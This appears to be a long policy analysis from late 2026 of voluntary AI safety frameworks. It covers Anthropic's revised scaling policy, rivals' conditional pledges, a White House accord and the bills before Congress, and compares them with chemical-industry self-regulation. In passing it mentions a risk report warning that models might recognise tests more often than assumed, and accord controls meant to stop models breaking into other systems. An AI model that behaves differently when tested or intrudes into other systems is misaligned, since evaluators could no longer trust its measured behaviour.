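In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards. But it moved most of the stricter measures for more capable models into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix contains what is left of the promise to pause, which covers three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

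| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay as needed until it can |
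| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix doesn't cover the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, so Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. The size of Anthropic's lead also limits its promise in the first situation. A company three months ahead could delay for about three months before its lead disappeared, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to know whether they apply.

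The company added some procedures for going ahead with a dangerous model. If it justifies the decision partly by citing the risks other developers already create, it must publish what it knows about those developers and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules make the decision slower and more visible, but they still allow the company to go ahead.

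Chris Painter of METR approved of the greater openness but worried about "frog-boiling". Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could trigger a halt. Without such a trigger, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Removing it also makes the policy less credible, because outsiders can catch a company ignoring a threshold much more easily than making a bad overall judgment.

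### The changes since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, and its policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the latest. In April, Anthropic added that it could also pause in situations outside the appendix. It said this did not significantly change the substance, since it had always been free to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, but a careless company could just as easily write the same sentence.

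Two less noticeable changes in July matter more. Anthropic narrowed its definition of a highly capable model. Either its models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must be accelerating dramatically, probably because of automated research. Steady progress doesn't count if AI tools are only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The appendix's promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, so a narrower definition can postpone them. But Anthropic has since said that it met this threshold. Whether the appendix now requires a delay therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, which outsiders can't check.

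The other change affects who can see complete risk reports. In February, Anthropic promised to share them with all its regular-clearance staff. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive, which is reasonable. But employees who have read the full report are among the few people who could tell if a public version was misleading, and there may now be fewer of them. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising to disclose every redaction in the public version.

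### Promises that depend on rivals

Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend on its rivals' conduct. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to publicly acknowledge the change, find that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

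| Policy | Starting point | How rivals' conduct changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | May loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if safeguards fall behind | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Adequate safeguards before releasing a "High" model | May relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
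| Anthropic, 2026 | Keep current safeguards, with no general promise to pause | Must delay if it has a clear lead, or to match rivals that all have strong safeguards |

OpenAI's condition is easier to check than the one Anthropic set in 2024 because outsiders can see whether a rival has released a model. Anthropic's condition could rest on a prediction that a rival was about to pass a threshold, and a company that wants to lower its safeguards can always make that prediction. Both conditions require the company to judge how good another developer's safeguards are, usually from the outside.

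A company's promise to pause can be more believable if it applies only while its rivals hold back. Suppose being trusted in future is worth 40 to the company, and breaking its promise would gain it 20 while its rivals hold back, or 60 if one of them races ahead. If it promises to pause whatever its rivals do, it will break that promise as soon as one of them races, and anyone who works this out will not believe it. If it promises to pause only while the others hold back, it has no reason to break its word, because it would lose 40 to gain 20.

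However, the public gets less from the conditional promise because it lapses in a race, when people most want a company to slow down. It is also more likely to lapse when a company has many competitors. If each of five rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without proper safeguards, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. That one release could free every company with a similar clause from its promise.

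A company's behavior when it can't tell how careful its rivals are may matter most. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and would lower it only if competitors weren't doing the same. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about rivals, which used to be a reason to keep the safeguards, therefore no longer prevents Anthropic from going ahead.

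### The case that Anthropic corrected a mistake

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and those that had paused would lose their ability to do safety research. In February, Anthropic also cited its ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. It could have formally kept the old promise by defining the next levels of safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

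Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the new text. They think Anthropic had three options. If it had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They were also less troubled by the loss of the promise because they had never thought a pause very likely.

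Thomas described something like grief for the first policy but still considers the new one better. Thomas thinks precise thresholds tied to precise safeguards led Anthropic to work on the wrong things and didn't reduce risk much in the conditions of 2026. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, also called the old policy "obviously unworkable". He wants the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thinks it would be strange to stop because of a promise it should never have made.

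### The case that it broke its word

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had violated the old policy, but still thinks the company "importantly broke promises" that other people had relied on. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a commitment is only useful if people can rely on it when circumstances are unfavorable. Anthropic withdrew this one because competition was fierce and governments weren't helping, which is when outsiders would most have wanted it to hold.

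The old exception also makes the rewrite harder to justify, because it already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was about to overtake it. Anthropic writes in the new policy that the race it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise, waited for the emergency and then explained publicly why it was using the exception. Williams and Freund's worry about biased risk estimates is a fair objection to that plan, but the new policy doesn't remove the problem, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from everyone else's.

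Timing is another problem. According to Thomas, staff throughout the company could already read early discussion of a policy like the third version in January 2025. Outsiders learned of the change 13 months later. Anyone who joined or defended Anthropic in those months because of its promise to pause would have wanted to know that the company was thinking of dropping it, even though companies discuss many drafts they never adopt and the board approved this one only shortly before publication.

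Some LessWrong users see a pattern of AI companies abandoning safety promises. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the site, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and that this was a reason to worry less. After Anthropic did push it, he says, the policy became the new reason to worry less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says AI companies abandon safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", and could recall only one exception.

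Yudkowsky's rule is too sweeping, because Anthropic did put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in 2025. But as the reputation model predicts, Anthropic kept the promise it could meet at reasonable cost and dropped the one that might have made it fall behind the other leading developers. This doesn't prove that it acted selfishly, because a company that sincerely believed a lone pause would be dangerous would have done the same.

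The critics are right that Anthropic let people believe for more than two years that its promise to pause was almost unconditional, and did little to correct them. Most of them don't want it to pause merely because it once said it would. Anthropic was right to be open once it had decided not to keep the promise, but it should have explained how conditional the promise was in 2023, when doing so might have lost it recruits and goodwill.

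Anthropic's defenders are right that an impossible promise doesn't protect anyone. Williams and Freund conclude from this that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument implied. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer this criticism.

Karnofsky complained that people had treated the policy as a set of hard commitments, and saw the angry reaction to the change as further evidence that such commitments were a mistake. Mowshowitz replied that this was how the commitments were meant to work, because "if you break the commitments, people will get mad at you". The reputation model supports Mowshowitz. Without a legal penalty, a company that breaks its word mainly risks making people angry, and their anger matters only if they have something the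 company needs. Safety researchers can refuse to work for Anthropic, but they provide very little of its revenue.

### What would settle the question

Anthropic has kept several of its newer promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. It also published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, with sections on how its conclusions might be wrong, including that its models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. This is a good record, but keeping these promises required far less sacrifice than a pause would, and the jailbreak method is useful to the company regardless of the promise.

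Outsiders would learn more from a sacrifice that a careless company would refuse to make. If being believed is worth 10 and a delay costs 12, a company that cares only about money will refuse the delay, but a careful company might accept it because it also values the reduction in risk.

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had made such sacrifices, holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the company has sometimes done admirable things at substantial cost, though he finds other decisions deeply disappointing. He later added that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's decisions in ways that aren't obvious. To judge these sacrifices, outsiders would need to know how much revenue each decision cost and whether the company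 had a real choice.

Anthropic's training delay, announced on 30 November, shows how hard this is to judge. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend it beyond six weeks if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. A delay like this could cost the company sales, but its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

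Rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. If it does, investors thought the delay was worth more than it cost, and a careless company might also have delayed. The delay would then be weak evidence of Anthropic's character, but it would help the case for frameworks, because companies would have a financial reason to be cautious. In either case, Anthropic was not keeping an old promise, since nine months earlier it had withdrawn its general promise to pause.

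OpenAI's pauses in 2026 have the same limitation as evidence, because the company has not shown that its framework required them.

A better test would start with a promise a developer had published well in advance, with a condition outsiders could verify. The developer would have to meet that condition while its rivals kept going, and hold back long enough to lose customers. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts as a listed company, so a delay of six months or a year would probably show up in its revenue. Outside evaluators could confirm that it had a finished model it could have sold.

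If evaluators found that Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, and Anthropic went ahead without a strong argument that the risk was contained, it would break even the narrow promise it kept in February. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period in a way that is "importantly costly".

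## Whether voluntary frameworks delay or speed binding law

A law with penalties would make developers' promises much easier to believe, so it matters whether voluntary frameworks bring such a law closer. Critics think the frameworks delay or prevent it, because legislators and voters come to feel that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Defenders think they help bring it about. Economists developed the critics' argument long before anyone published an AI framework, while studying companies that voluntarily cut pollution.

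### The forestalling model

Campaigning for a law is expensive because people have to organize, raise money and lobby. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that companies can exploit this by voluntarily doing just enough that the law is no longer worth campaigning for.

Suppose a safety law is worth 60 to the public, and a campaign for it costs 30 and is sure to succeed. The public nets 30 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily take precautions worth 20, the public still does better by campaigning. If the precautions are worth 30, a campaign would leave the public no better off, so it drops the campaign.

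The public nets 30 either way. The companies are better off, because they provide 30 worth of safety instead of 60, and nobody spends anything on a campaign. So evidence that a company acted to head off a law doesn't by itself show that it harmed anyone.

How much the companies have to do depends on what the campaign would cost.

| Cost of a campaign | What the public nets from the law | Voluntary action needed to end the campaign |
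|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

When people can easily campaign for regulation, companies make more voluntary concessions, even if no one campaigns. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals. They treated growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by releasing less of these chemicals.

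The result that the public loses nothing depends on people judging the voluntary action correctly. Suppose the precautions are worth 10 but people believe they are worth 30. They call off the campaign and end up with 10 instead of 30. Misjudgment is a bigger danger with AI than with pollution, because a factory's neighbors can test the air, while very few people outside a developer can tell whether its safeguards work.

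The result also fails if some of the people at risk can't campaign, for instance because they live abroad or haven't been born yet. Suppose 40 of the law's 60 would go to people who can organize and 20 to people who can't. The organizers would pay the full 30 for a campaign and net only 10, so companies can satisfy them with precautions worth 10 to them. If those precautions help no one else, the public gets 10 in total, compared with the 30 it would have had under the law after paying for the campaign.

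Another weakness of safety frameworks is that developers can rewrite or withdraw them, whereas a factory that has installed a chimney filter will probably keep it. Suppose the companies drop their precautions halfway through, when the public has received 15 of the promised 30. A law covering the remaining half would be worth only 30, and a campaign would still cost 30, so nobody restarts the campaign. The public ends up with 15, half of what it would have netted by campaigning at the start.

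A weak voluntary agreement may also result from the failure to pass a law rather than cause it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap way to head off clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they can instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a pollution tax impossible. A weak pledge without a law fits both theories, so it doesn't show whether the pledge prevented the law or the law's failure led to the pledge.

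### How frameworks could help a law pass

Frameworks could speed up a law in two ways. A company that already runs a test has shown that it is feasible, so rivals can't easily tell legislators otherwise. The company also has a reason to want its rivals bound by law. In a review of why companies cut pollution voluntarily, Innes and Sam (2008) list bringing about tighter standards that raise rivals' costs as one motive, and deterring lobbying for tighter standards as another.

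The second motive may not extend to laws that require more than a developer already does. Suppose one developer spends 10 on safety and its rival spends nothing. A law that requires both to spend 10 would take away the rival's advantage and add only some paperwork for the first developer, so the first developer should support it. A law that requires both to spend 30 would cost the first developer another 20, so it may well oppose that law.

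A developer therefore has a commercial reason to support a law about as strict as its own framework, but not a much stricter one. Frameworks could speed up modest laws and delay demanding ones, in which case each side would be right about one kind of law. CSIS's comparison of state bills fits this, since the bills that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice.

### The pledges of 2023 and the two California bills

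The Biden administration continued to pursue regulation after the first joint pledge. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced a second group of signatories, presented the promises as immediate steps for companies while the administration moved "urgently on regulatory action". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, strongly supported the first round in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped that it would lead to binding measures.

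An executive order followed in October 2023. It required companies to disclose large training runs to the government, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25*. The pledges probably neither caused nor delayed the order, because officials were already working on regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 for reasons unrelated to the frameworks.

California's SB 1047 is a better test because the companies' promises were part of the debate over the bill. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would only require large developers to do what they had already committed to doing, which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. An opponent could respond that the state doesn't need a law if the companies are already testing.

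Governor Newsom gave other reasons for vetoing the bill. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He may have had reasons he left out of the message, and the industry had lobbied hard, but there is little sign that the frameworks persuaded him that a law was unnecessary.

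The companies' positions on SB 1047 don't support the idea that a developer with a framework wants the law to bind its rivals. OpenAI and Google both had frameworks and opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for a weaker version and, after amendments, said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported it, although xAI had not published a framework. A likely reason for the opposition is that the bill required much more than the companies had promised, including outside audits and liability for catastrophes.

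SB 53 required less, and it passed a year later. The frameworks probably did help in this case. Legislators credited them in the law's opening findings, and Anthropic could endorse a bill that mostly required what it was already doing. But Newsom's expert report also helped, and some companies tried to use voluntary agreements to soften the state's rules. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

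Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law at all. This weakens the argument that the frameworks kept California from enacting a stronger law by giving legislators an easier model to copy.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 looks much more like a way to forestall binding law than to speed it up. President Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. It starts from the premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

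The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in most detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't break into other systems.
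2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord's four-layer structure resembles how banks check their own risks, and it addresses a weakness of the frameworks, that the people who launch a model often also judge its safety. But the accord sets no capability threshold or level of risk at which a company must stop, so a developer could have all four layers working perfectly and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

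It also has no penalties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to.

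The signatories' only comment on future law was that it "may make sense" at some point to turn the four layers into legal requirements. They gave no date or condition for doing so.

The signatories disagreed about the document's purpose. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". But David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as treating the job as finished. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

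Outside reactions were mostly skeptical. NPR quoted two computer scientists at the University of Southern California: Shri Narayanan, who thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety, and Robin Jia, who questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The harshest verdict was the headline of a 2026 article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*.

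The December and January deadlines for the accord's main goals make it easier for outsiders to see whether the companies have acted, but they are as voluntary as the rest of the accord. Company leaders agreed to them with the chairs of Trump's AI task force on 3 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the January dates cover control standards as well as board reviews.

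### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made several of these promises compulsory. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incidents posed an imminent threat to national security.

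Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. His objection doesn't show how the full Senate would have voted.

The timing suggests that the accord did not kill the bill. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had found no consensus, with Trump opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early on the morning of 29 September that separate negotiations had stalled too, hours before the executives had lunch at the White House. Senators may have known that an accord was coming, but a bill already faced plenty of other obstacles.

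Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) recorded the reasons that members of Congress gave that day.

| Member | Position | Reason given | Use of voluntary promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz (R) | Blocked Warner's bill | It gave the board and Commerce too much power and left differing state laws in place | None reported |
| Mike Johnson (R), House speaker | Promised further deliberation but no bill | Congress should "keep steady hands at the wheel" | Praised the companies' principles instead of describing a law |
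| Thom Tillis (R) | Wanted to get the process started | One meeting could not settle AI regulation | Wanted to learn which self-imposed rules companies could work within |
| Brian Schatz (D) | Supported the bill | Companies heading for enormous share sales will put profit first | Argued that they were no substitute for law |
| Andy Kim (D) | Supported the bill | Recent safety incidents | Also cited steps that some companies had taken |

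Only Johnson used the accord as the forestalling argument predicts. Tillis came closer to Karnofsky's view of company rules as a first draft, and Kim treated the companies' own steps as compatible with a law. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", as Anthropic did in the bill it was circulating. He said he was still working on a catastrophic-risk bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

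Lyon's explanation fits these events best. Trump had promised that same morning that the government would not limit AI development, and he could veto any bill that did. The accord gave the administration something to announce after it had already decided against regulation. It probably also made Johnson more comfortable with inaction, but this forestalled legislation only slightly if no bill was about to pass.

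The companies' motives are unclear. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described executives asking for rules in mid-September while Trump and Congress held back. An industry that wants to avoid rules would not normally ask for them, but asking for a law carries little risk when the president is sure to refuse. The threat of a stricter law was also growing. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. After the signing, Gold's *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (2026) found industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress. The timing fits the forestalling model, in which companies offer more when a law becomes more likely, but it would also fit if the summer's incidents had really frightened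 the companies.

Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### Money and federal preemption

Much of the fight over binding law has been about whether states may have their own AI rules, and voluntary frameworks seem to have had very little effect on that dispute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year Republican leaders tried to put preemption of state laws into the annual defense bill and failed again. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December.

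Supporters of preemption usually argue that fifty sets of state rules would burden developers and help China, an argument that doesn't depend on whether companies keep their promises. They have also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that wants a single national standard, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger protections.

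The two companies with the best-known frameworks had money or executives on opposite sides, so you evidently can't infer from a company's having a framework whether its leaders want state laws to survive.

In the model, though, this spending could weaken voluntary frameworks without defeating a single bill. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising needs more support before backing a safety law, so campaigning for one becomes more expensive. If the cost of campaigning rises from 30 to 50, companies can satisfy the public with voluntary action worth 10 instead of 30. It would look as if the companies had simply lost interest.

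The money may have had little effect. After the November midterms, the publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring safety had done well.

### The bills before Congress

Preemption has also been weakening in the bills themselves. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators in September were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state laws.

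By early December there were three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
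- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

The incidents and the election explain this shift much better than the frameworks do. The frameworks had existed for three years without leading to bills like these, and requiring approval before release goes well beyond anything the companies had promised. The frameworks are most likely to have influenced the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, so they would find it hard to argue that evaluators can't work inside a developer. Their promises may have made the idea look practical without gaining it any votes.

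None of these bills has passed. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

### What would settle the question

Legislators' stated reasons are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers could record whether each floor speech, committee analysis and veto message treats voluntary promises as a reason to act, a reason to wait, or neither. Stated reasons can be excuses, so researchers would also want companies' private letters. A letter asking a senator to wait because of the accord would be much better evidence of forestalling than Johnson's remarks to reporters.

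Changes in support for a bill would also help show whether a pledge affected it. If 15 senators were ready to back a bill the week before a pledge and only 8 the week after, with no other news in between, the pledge probably reduced support for it. That is harder to infer for September 2026, when there was a great deal of other news.

Comparing jurisdictions is more promising, because the large developers publish the same frameworks everywhere. California, New York and the European Union passed binding rules while those frameworks were in force, and the US Congress did not. Frameworks therefore don't prevent legislation by themselves, and local politics must explain much of the difference. The frameworks could still have weakened or delayed legislation in all four places, and this comparison wouldn't show it.

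South Korea and Britain are a closer comparison. They hosted the Seoul summit together in May 2024 and received the same commitments from the same companies. South Korea passed a general AI law that December, which imposes safety duties on the most powerful models and carries small fines. Britain's government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by early 2026. With only two countries to compare, any other difference between them could explain why one legislated and the other had not.

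The accord will provide a more direct test in 2027. A bill that only made its four layers compulsory would require little new work from the signatories if they have met their own deadlines. If they support such a bill, defenders of voluntary frameworks will have a good example of a voluntary promise turning into law. If they tell the new Congress that the accord makes a bill unnecessary, critics will have evidence that voluntary commitments forestall law, which they have mostly lacked so far. The companies' response to a bill that adds a level of risk at which they must stop would be even more informative, since none of them can say that they already do that.

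## When self-regulation has worked in other industries

Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and stockbrokers have all regulated themselves to some extent, and for much longer than AI developers have. Researchers have compared chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme with similar ones that stayed out, and the results mostly count against relying on promises alone. The nuclear industry seems to have done better, probably because it had stronger ways to deal with a bad operator.

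### Who writes, who checks and who punishes

People use "self-regulation" for several arrangements that leave different jobs to the company.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Companies or their trade association | The same companies | The association, or nobody |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company, with a public body's approval | The company's compliance staff, whom the public body audits | The public body or a court |
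| Management-based regulation | Each company, because the law requires it to plan for its own risks | The company, with some government inspection | The public body or a court |
| Meta-regulation | Mostly companies | Companies, while a public body watches how well they regulate themselves | Varies |

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue for enforced self-regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company knows its own operations, so it can write rules that fit them and update those rules quickly. Under their proposal, once a public body approves the rules, breaking them is an offense. If managers overrule the compliance staff, the staff must tell the regulator.

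Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed an enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts with persuasion, and only if the company keeps refusing to cooperate does it move up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a license. Most cases should end with persuasion or a warning, because companies know they could eventually lose their license.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described management-based regulation in 2003. A standard example is food safety law, which requires processors to identify where contamination could happen and plan how to prevent it. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where companies differ a lot and the government can't easily measure the result it wants. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, and the framework duties in California and New York are a form of management-based regulation. They fall short of enforced self-regulation because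 no official has to approve the framework.

Meta-regulation is the broadest of these ideas. Christine Parker used the term for public oversight of how companies regulate themselves, while Coglianese and Evan Mendelson used it for deliberate attempts by outsiders to get companies to regulate themselves. The AI frameworks of 2023 were pure self-regulation, like the chemical industry programme that researchers have studied most closely.

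### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later the main American chemical trade association created a code called Responsible Care and made every member adopt it. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations write codes like this only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled any company for failing. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI developers grade themselves in much the same way.

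*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three ways a self-regulation programme can fail. Bad companies may join to hide among good ones, members may sign up and then do little, and companies that stay out may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), looked for these failures in data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size making the same kind of product. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members. A second analysis, which relied on companies that joined or left during the period, found no significant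 effect in either direction.

The industry as a whole cut its toxic releases by nearly half over those years. A member could have cited this decline as proof that Responsible Care worked, and without a comparison group nobody could have shown otherwise. After 1990, non-members began cutting their releases faster but members did not, so the programme may have done more to reduce releases at companies outside it, perhaps by drawing attention to them.

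The comparison was still weak because companies chose whether to join, and those that joined may have had plants that were harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by using facts about a company's other plants. If local pressure in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, for example, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons that have little to do with conditions in Louisiana. That plant's pollution is therefore a fairer test of membership's effect.

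They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out between three and four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no difference on average, and an increase of 7–9% only in some of its calculations. None of these studies found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

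The programme seems to have prevented accidents, though. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Even on the lower estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

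One explanation is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, while other people breathe most of its routine pollution. If so, voluntary frameworks should work best against AI failures that hurt the developer. A developer has good reasons to prevent theft of its model weights, but much weaker reasons to delay a profitable model because of a small risk to everybody else.

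### What outside certification added

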